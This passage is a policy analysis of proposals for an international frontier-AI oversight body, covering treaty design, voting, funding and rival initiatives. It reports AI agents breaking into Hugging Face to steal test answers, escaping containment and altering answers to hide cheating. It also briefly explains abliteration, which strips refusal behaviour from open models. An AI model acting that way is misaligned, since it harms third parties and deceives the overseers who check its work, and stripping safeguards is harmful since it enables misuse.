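It was also slow. At the same pace, a treaty on frontier AI would come into force in May 2030, counting from the publication of the Call. Even this may be optimistic, since Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant feature of the talks was "that they succeeded".

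Part of the delay is avoidable. The IAEA had a preparatory commission of eighteen countries from the day its Statute opened for signature. The commission could borrow money from the UN, and it planned the budget, staff and headquarters while governments ratified the Statute. A similar commission for AI could agree on test methods and a form for incident reports before it had any power to inspect.

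The rule for entry into force matters even more, because an AI treaty that required both the United States and China to ratify would give each a veto over everyone else's agreement. The IAEA Statute required eighteen ratifications, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so neither superpower could block it alone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 countries it lists. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, so thirty years later it is still not in force.

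### A wider mandate for an existing body

The leaders ask states to build on existing mechanisms, and expanding one can be quick. The FATF, for example, dealt only with money laundering until the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the end of October its members had added terrorist financing to its mandate and adopted new standards. They already had a secretariat and a way of assessing one another, and they all wanted the change.

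No existing body fits frontier AI neatly. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has almost every country as a member, but it has no experience of testing dangerous models. The OECD already collects developers' safety reports, but China is not a member, and the United States could block a new mandate because the OECD normally decides by consensus. The Network of safety institutes has the most relevant staff, but it is a forum for comparing methods, and its ten members would have to turn it into an organisation with duties. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found early work on standards at ISO and elsewhere, but little oversight or certification.

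The new institution could prepare for later agreements as the IAEA did. The IAEA's founders authorised it to apply safeguards to any arrangement between countries if the parties asked. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the agency could therefore begin inspecting whole countries without an amendment to its Statute.

A charter for an AI institution could include the same kind of clause. If the United States and China later agreed to limit some kind of training, they could ask the institution to check compliance, even if it had begun as little more than a secretariat. The clause would cost nothing at the founding and would spare the two countries from having to build an inspectorate themselves, though they would still have to trust the institution enough to use it.

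### A club that others may join

A club needs agreement only from its founders, so it can form quickly. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Mills reports that it launched a year later with 29 signatory countries. The G7 created the FATF in July 1989, and the FATF issued its first recommendations the following April.

Ho and colleagues argue that smaller groups may be the best way to deal with urgent risks at first because they decide faster. They also warn that countries left out at the beginning may be harder to enlist later, because they would have to accept rules they had no part in writing. The FATF has largely overcome this problem, since many non-members follow its standards out of self-interest. An AI group without the United States would have less to offer non-members.

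The countries behind the Call could still test some verification methods. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have attracted large data-centre projects and could admit inspectors, install power meters and try re-running declared work. Such a trial would show whether the equipment worked, what it cost and whether inspectors could keep companies' secrets. It would not reveal what American or Chinese laboratories were doing at home.

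Too many exclusive clubs would leave much of the world without a say in AI governance. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives (reported in Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). A club could reduce excluded countries' mistrust by publishing its entry conditions and letting outsiders comment on draft standards.

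Some scholars doubt that governments will choose just one route. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the search for a single global institution had faded and that many people expected several overlapping ones. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes three efforts under way: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's processes.

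Overlap isn't necessarily a problem if the work can be divided. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international action on incident monitoring, among other tasks. An incident register could be open to every country from the start. Inspection depends much more on trust and could begin among a smaller group of countries.

The process that founded the IAEA combined speed with broad participation. A small group drafted the Statute, a larger group revised it, and almost every government could then take part in the final conference. The Call's signatories are in a weaker position than the eight original drafters, who included the United States, Britain and the main Western producers of uranium, because few of the leading AI developers are based in the Call's twenty countries.

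### Votes and seats

Under **one state, one vote**, Moldova's vote would count as much as China's. Small countries would see this as fair, and no one could say that rich countries had written the rules for everyone else. But the United States would have only one vote out of 193. It was on the losing side in the committee vote of November 2026, and a government that expects to lose such votes has little reason to let the winners inspect its companies. The rule also represents governments better than it represents people, because India would have no more votes than Iceland.

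The IAEA's founders considered two ways of giving more influence to the countries that mattered most. One was to weight votes by how much each country contributed, but their experts said the contributions would be too hard to value. The other was to give the United States, Britain, France and Canada permanent Board seats, but other countries were likely to catch up, and a permanent member might never contribute much. All eight drafters then wanted permanent seats for themselves.

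The IAEA's founders reserved some seats on its Board but gave no country a permanent one. Today the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and to the most advanced member from each of eight world regions that has none among the ten. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, elects another 22 members, mostly by regional quotas that include five seats for Latin America and four for Africa.

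An AI version would almost certainly seat the United States and China. The order after them is debatable, because a country could claim to be advanced on the basis of its models, data centres or chip factories. The Netherlands, for example, would rank far higher on chip factories than on models. Drafters could reduce the argument by specifying a measure in the treaty, such as the amount of AI computing power on a country's territory.

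Politics would probably still influence who gets a seat. In 1977 the IAEA's Board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid. The ICAO Council also has seats for countries of chief importance in air transport, but the ICAO assembly elects the countries that fill them, and Russia lost its seat in 2022.

A reserved seat gives a leading state information and a voice, but no veto. The IAEA's Board usually decides by simple majority, so Russia and China could not prevent its report on Iran in September 2026. The United States and China might therefore demand more than a seat. One compromise would require two majorities for any new duty on developers, one among all Board members and one among the countries that host frontier developers. A simple majority could still publish a technical finding or call a meeting.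 If only two or three countries hosted such developers, they would have something close to a veto over new duties, but they could not stop publication of a dangerous test result.

Regional seats matter to countries that use frontier models but do not build them. They would also give representation to Latin America, which has no signatory to the Call. But a seat allocation can remain in place after the circumstances it was designed for have changed. In 1999, IAEA members approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but the change needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members and had not come into force 25 years later.

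The IAEA admits only states. An institution with the same rule would exclude the European Commission, the one signatory that can already fine AI developers. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization changed its constitution in 1991 so that the European Community could join, and a new treaty could allow such membership from the start.

### Who would pay

The UN cannot afford a large new body. Its members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The Assembly had just cut the regular budget from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion for 2026 and approved eliminating thousands of posts.

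The AI Panel and Dialogue already operate without a budget increase. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secured funds to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. If these countries can't afford to send delegates, they will get little use from their equal votes.

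Voluntary funding can also undermine trust in a body that judges companies. The Assembly requires donors' contributions to the Panel and Dialogue to be public, which helps. But an institution that used OpenAI's donations to test OpenAI's models would struggle to convince people that it was independent, even if its staff were scrupulous.

A treaty can set compulsory shares instead. The IAEA bases its scale on the UN's, under which the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. Suppose an AI testing body cost $80 million a year, as much as Britain's AISI:

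United States: 80 × 0.22 = $17.6 million

China: 80 × 0.20 = $16 million

If both stayed out, the other members would have to find another $33.6 million, a small sum for a group that includes Germany, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. If the Call's twenty countries split the whole $80 million equally, each would pay $4 million, though Kenya and Moldova would reasonably expect to pay much less. Money is therefore a serious obstacle for an institution inside the UN, but a much smaller one for a club or a treaty body of modest size.

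Making dues compulsory does not guarantee that countries will pay them. An IAEA member loses its vote when its arrears reach two years' dues, but that may not deter a powerful country. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 with dues unpaid. A new institution could protect itself by capping any one country's share and keeping enough in reserve to cover a year's costs.

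### No draft so far

None of the twenty countries appears to have submitted a resolution or draft mandate for the institution between the Call's publication and early December 2026. Governments often circulate such texts privately first, so a draft may already be in progress.

They will have an opening at the UN in 2027. The second Dialogue will take place in New York alongside a UN science and technology forum that usually meets in May. Its co-chairs must consult governments on priorities for international AI governance, and the results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Members may also decide during that session whether the Panel and Dialogue continue. A government that wants the Assembly to create the institution, or to start talks on a treaty, would do well to circulate a text before the Dialogue.

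## Support, opposition and competing initiatives

A government that circulates a text in 2027 will find that others have largely decided their positions. The United States rejects global control of AI. China favours the UN but has also founded its own organisation. France and Britain, which were not among the Call's first signatories, have each started an initiative that would do part of the proposed institution's work.

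The Call's initiators argue that governments should not leave a dangerous technology to the people who build it. Støre implied this in his comparison with defence companies losing control of their products. Micaelsen told NRK that governments must use diplomacy because a few companies do the research. The Call's main problem is that most of those companies are American and the American government did not sign.

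### What the Security Council heard

Two days after the Call appeared, the heads of two frontier companies gave the UN Security Council the kind of warning Støre had described. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Altman as saying "We could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly.

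France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting because, according to Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was concerned that serious accidents had happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise they were supposed to solve. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over those five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Barrot thinks it would be naive to assume that governments know about every such case.

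Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Besides shared incident reporting, he wanted governments to license frontier AI and agree to promote systems that are safe by design. He has some stake in the last request because it matches the research of LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Licensing was probably the most demanding proposal of the day, because developers would need a government's permission to go ahead.

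The companies say competition forces them to hurry. Bengio rejected this argument: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right about decisions that affect only one company. OpenAI, for example, did not need a rival's consent to isolate a test properly. Slowing the development of new models is harder. A company that did so alone could lose customers and staff, and competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing on a common pace. Governments could solve that problem by imposing the same rule on every company and checking that each one follows it.

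According to Xinhua, Altman said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This condition would apply earlier than the EU code, which lets developers judge for themselves whether a model's risk is acceptable, and would put the burden of proof on the developer. In Xinhua's account, Altman did not say who would judge the evidence. He also asked for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities.

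Amodei started with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This ban would add little to governments' existing obligations, because the Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden states to develop these weapons by any method since 1975. It would add more if it required AI developers to stop their customers from using AI this way. The convention also has no inspectors, which shows that states can agree on a ban without agreeing on how to check compliance. Amodei separately proposed a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security.

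Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full agent traces, the records of each step an agent takes. Investigators could learn much more from a trace than from a company's summary, although a public trace of a successful attack might help other attackers. Delangue worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest. He recommended more open-source AI, which his company hosts.

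No specific proposal in these accounts of the meeting includes inspectors. Brakel says that both Amodei and Altman have proposed on-site inspectors, but they asked the Council for milder measures. Amodei's verification systems could involve inspections or rely on tests that a company runs under agreed conditions.

Council members disagreed about what to do. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". The United States and Russia opposed giving control to an international body, for different reasons, and either could veto a binding resolution. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the countries behind the Call, had seats on the Council but no veto.

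### The American objection

A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said his government would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, but would watch it closely and try to keep the American lead safely and responsibly.

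Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the objection in the Security Council. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", and that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. He implied that a worldwide body would hold America back, and that its allies and partners gain more from America's lead than they would from a say in how America uses it.

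Kratsios's point about governance structures applies to the Call, because the leaders asked states to explore a new structure. They did not ask for a pause, so his point about one does not apply.

The American government already exercises some control over AI, but it objects to sharing that control with other governments. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models, and its own centre tests models from several companies. Its objection is understandable, because inspections would fall mainly on American companies. But it fits less well with Kratsios's offer to allies, since AI accidents affect them too. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which Barrot describes as a Franco-American platform.

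### China, Russia and the UN

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called on countries to cooperate and to give equal weight to development and security, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The subheading of The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) sums up China's position as a call for shared global governance. A government could hold these positions and support almost any institution, or none. Shang and Tan's summary of Fu's remarks does not mention inspections or thresholds, which would be much harder tests of China's support.

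China does not oppose oversight within the UN, where it can often count on the votes of developing countries. But it has also acted outside the UN through its World AI Cooperation Organization, which started with nine more countries than the Call had two months later. China would have less influence in an institution designed by Norway and Finland, and it needs one less now that it has its own organization. A UN body would probably suit it better than an institution made up of the Call's signatories.

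Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but said each state should choose its own controls. He added that international dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. This would leave little for the proposed institution to do, because there would be no common standard to verify and a single government could stop a meeting from recommending anything.

Some governments that did not sign the Call want stronger rules than the leaders proposed. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly that failing to address regulation of large technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". He accused a few companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Brazil might therefore support an institution inside the UN, even though no Latin American government signed the Call at its launch.

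The UN still has a modest role. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI safety one-on-one with China. Before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. After the summit, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

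Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, other governments can't know what either side promised, and nobody can check whether the two countries keep their promises.

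An incident channel would be useful even if the two countries agreed on nothing else. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power company during a test, a quick message from Beijing could stop Washington from treating the accident as an attack. But if the same agent also broke into a Kenyan bank, Kenya would get no warning through a bilateral channel.

Nuclear history suggests that a private arrangement can come first and a wider one later. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might risk starting a war. A convention open to all states followed fifteen years later, in September 1986, prompted by the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier. Countries can send their notifications under the convention through the IAEA.

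The American and Chinese governments could help a wider body much sooner by publishing their definition of an incident. An international register could adopt it, and the most important companies would already be using it. The two governments could also ask the new institution to verify a later agreement between them. So far they have announced neither step, and their talks mostly bypass the Call's signatories. Still, the talks are probably better for those signatories than no talks, since no wider institution can inspect much of frontier AI without American and Chinese consent.

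### What the companies stand to gain

In June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, as Gizmodo reported. Companies rarely ask for a regulator, and several suspicions about their motives are worth addressing.

One objection is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could threaten humanity must be impressive. Bengio told the Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the models' behaviour. His reply is convincing for the incidents, because Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the attack itself. Forecasts that AI could endanger all of humanity are harder to validate, so readers have more reason to discount those that come from people selling AI.

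Some also suspect that the companies want protection from lawsuits. In a negligence case, a court typically asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a company could cite its compliance with an internationally recognised standard as evidence that it did. Legislators could go further and bar claims against companies that complied, which lawyers call a safe harbour. An international standard would not create a safe harbour by itself, but companies could ask legislators to base one on it.

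In the Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in November, policy makers recognise that the law should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, to protect those affected and give companies "legal certainty". This wording could support either full or limited liability, because companies would have certainty whether the law made developers pay for all the damage they caused or capped their payments at a small sum. Governments could settle the question by writing into any standard that following it is a minimum duty and does not prevent victims from suing.

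Companies may also favour rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. If outside testing cost $2 million per model, that would be 0.02 per cent of annual AI spending for a company that spends $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that spends $20 million. Rules that apply only above a high level of spending or measured ability would avoid most of this effect. The list of companies that signed the Paris Call is also some evidence against this suspicion, because it includes smaller developers such as Synthesia and Black Forest Labs but not Google or Meta, which could easily afford the tests.

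A rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. But that self-interest is a good reason for governments to write the rule themselves and to listen to people who would gain nothing from it.

### The Paris Call

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that France did not sign the September appeal. President Macron had told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models, and that each region should be able to audit the systems it uses. On 9 November he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and several of them signed a separate declaration.

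The first six governments to sign the Paris Declaration were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Five of these nine countries, including both initiators, also back the Call. The other fifteen of the Call's twenty countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, are not on the Paris list.

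The main difference from the Call is that companies also signed. The Prime Minister of Canada lists ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has the same companies except Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the discussion but that neither the United States nor China signed.

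The signatories committed to establishing a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also committed to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in one format and creating a public repository, which might hold test methods and results. This could help Kenya's evaluators considerably, since they could compare a company's results with their own without asking anyone's permission.

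In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, together with independent evaluation. But the wording on developers' obligations to evaluators is much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders run a short test could therefore sign without changing what it does.

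Developers also commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the Call, which does not mention stopping a model. It would also cover the circumstances in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, the signatories set no common limit at which a developer must shut a model down. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models that have already been downloaded.

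The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories see value in classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This wording is even more cautious than that of the Call, in which the leaders wanted to explore creating an institution.

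### One word in two versions

Governments published slightly different texts of the declaration. In the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch text has the same words, but the Canadian text leaves out verification.

Neither government explains the difference on its page. The timing suggests that Canada published a slightly earlier draft. Its page is timestamped 13:40, which would be 19:40 in Paris if that is Ottawa time, and the French page appeared at 20:35. But the Canadian office edited its page that evening and still left the word out. Canada seems unlikely to have objected to the word, because Carney had signed the Call, in which the leaders ask for an institution that can "enable verification".

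The difference has little practical effect. In the full Dutch text, the word occurs only in this summary of the day's discussion, not in any of the three commitments. Even the signatories of the longer version therefore promised no verification beyond what independent evaluation would provide. The word would matter more if later negotiators cited the declaration as evidence that companies had accepted verification in principle. Companies could then reasonably question whether they had signed the version that contained it.

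### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the club of large economies, in 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that it would use the position to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four principles, which the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

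- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principles on openness and independent checks could become rules fairly easily, since the EU code already has deadlines for reporting incidents and a procedure for outside tests. The principle that people can tell when AI is going wrong is harder to turn into a rule, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's research. A rule could require developers to show in tests that they can detect and stop a misbehaving model, but nobody can yet promise that their methods would work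 on every model. The last principle is mostly a hope. Keeping AI away from bad actors would require separate rules on customers and on the security of model weights.

Burnham had asked AISI to publish a letter that briefed him on the growing risks. His office attributes his main warning to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, and does not repeat the letter's evidence. After those conversations, he said the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involves few or no humans. He called this a tipping point because AI could then improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Security Council had heard similar warnings in September, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

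If Burnham is right about the tipping point, his timetable looks slow, because the compact is planned for 2027 and METR's November trend would multiply the time horizon by ten within a year. AISI will publish details of new international standards sooner, before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so that governments have something specific to discuss. Burnham also offered other countries AISI's expertise and offered companies independent evaluation of their models. The British budget adds £500 million for several purposes, including frontier AI testing and cyber defence.

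The G20's advantage over the Call's signatories is that it includes both the United States and China. It normally works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so Britain will have to find wording that the American government accepts. The G20 might agree to voluntary testing and prompt incident reports, but a permanent body with a right to inspect would meet Trump's objection. Norway and Finland are not in the G20, which includes only five of the twenty countries behind the Call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

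### How much each initiative would supply

The table compares the three initiatives with the functions that the leaders wanted the institution to have.

| Initiative | Standards | Verification | Meetings at a capability threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Call | A common framework, still to be written | Independent evaluation, with loose conditions | None |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | AISI to publish details | Independent experts, in principle | None so far |
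| US–China dialogue | No shared standard announced | None announced | None; a channel for incidents |

All three initiatives cover incidents, probably because there were so many in the summer of 2026 and because a government can share a report without admitting an inspector. The Paris and Manchester initiatives could together produce a standard that many companies and governments accept. None of the three would provide inspectors or look for undeclared training runs. If a model passed an agreed level of ability, none of them would bring governments together unless something had already gone wrong.

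The initiatives could therefore make the institution easier to establish, but they could equally become a reason not to build it. A finance ministry that has paid for AISI, a G20 compact and a public repository may well ask why it should also pay for a secretariat. Officials also have limited time to attend all of these meetings, especially in countries such as Moldova.

### Whether the Call is too weak

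The Future of Life Institute wanted far more than the leaders offered, including licences for developers and limits on using AI to build better AI. Aguirre and Brakel consider exploring an institution a poor answer to companies that say they may lose control of AI. Stanciuc reports a similar complaint about the Paris Call from the French safety group CeSIA, which said the call lacked enforcement power.

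A stronger Call would probably have had fewer signatures. Støre and Stubb gathered support from twenty countries in about a week, and many of those governments would have consulted their lawyers again before signing a demand for licences. But the vague wording did not bring in the United States or China, whose signatures would have mattered most. The leaders who signed could still have made definite commitments to each other without American consent, such as sharing incident reports or accepting each other's tests.

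The two positions are more similar than they seem. Burnham's tipping point is the same danger that Brakel wants to limit, and Altman told the Council that nobody should build a system without strong evidence that it is safe. If governments wrote Altman's condition into law, companies could not start the riskiest work on self-improving AI until they had that evidence. Neither the Call's signatories nor those in Paris adopted his condition.

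### Whether it would slow innovation or protect the leaders

Rules can delay useful products. Amodei told the Council about a molecular machine Anthropic had announced, which he said might provide a new way to edit genes. If a testing rule held up discoveries like this, patients would suffer. But the EU code suggests only about four weeks for most tests, which matters little for a treatment that will take years to reach patients, and a developer can often run tests while it prepares the release. A long queue at a licensing office would be a more serious obstacle.

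Miliband argued, in contrast, that people will get the full benefits of AI only if it is regulated. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which hesitate to rely on a system that no independent party has checked. It is less convincing as a general rule, because more than a billion people already use AI without an international standard. The effect on innovation will depend mainly on how the drafters write the rules, and the Call contains too little detail to predict it.

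The fear that rules will entrench the leading countries is stronger. Countries without a frontier developer often depend on open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers and adapt to their own languages. These models are also hard to make safe. In a technique called abliteration, someone finds the pattern in a model's internal calculations associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to remove it. The edited model then answers most questions it used to refuse. The developers who signed in Paris acknowledged both this risk and the importance of preserving the benefits of open weights.

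A strict rule against releasing open models would remove the danger from new ones but leave most countries renting AI from a few American companies or relying on older models. A rule that applied only above a measured level of dangerous ability would be fairer. Governments could keep using open models for translation or medicine, while developers held back those that could help someone make a virus. Countries without developers would still depend on whoever did the measuring, so they would need a role in the testing.

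Burnham's offer to open AISI to other countries could give Kenya practical help before any new institution exists. But AISI would still work for the British government, and companies could still withdraw its access. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, offered a different kind of help. He told the General Assembly that his country would set up a global AI hub, bringing together international organisations, development banks, industry and universities to spread the benefits of AI more evenly. Such a hub could pay for computing power and training in poorer countries, though Lee presented it as a way to tackle problems such as climate change and food security, not as a place to test frontier models.
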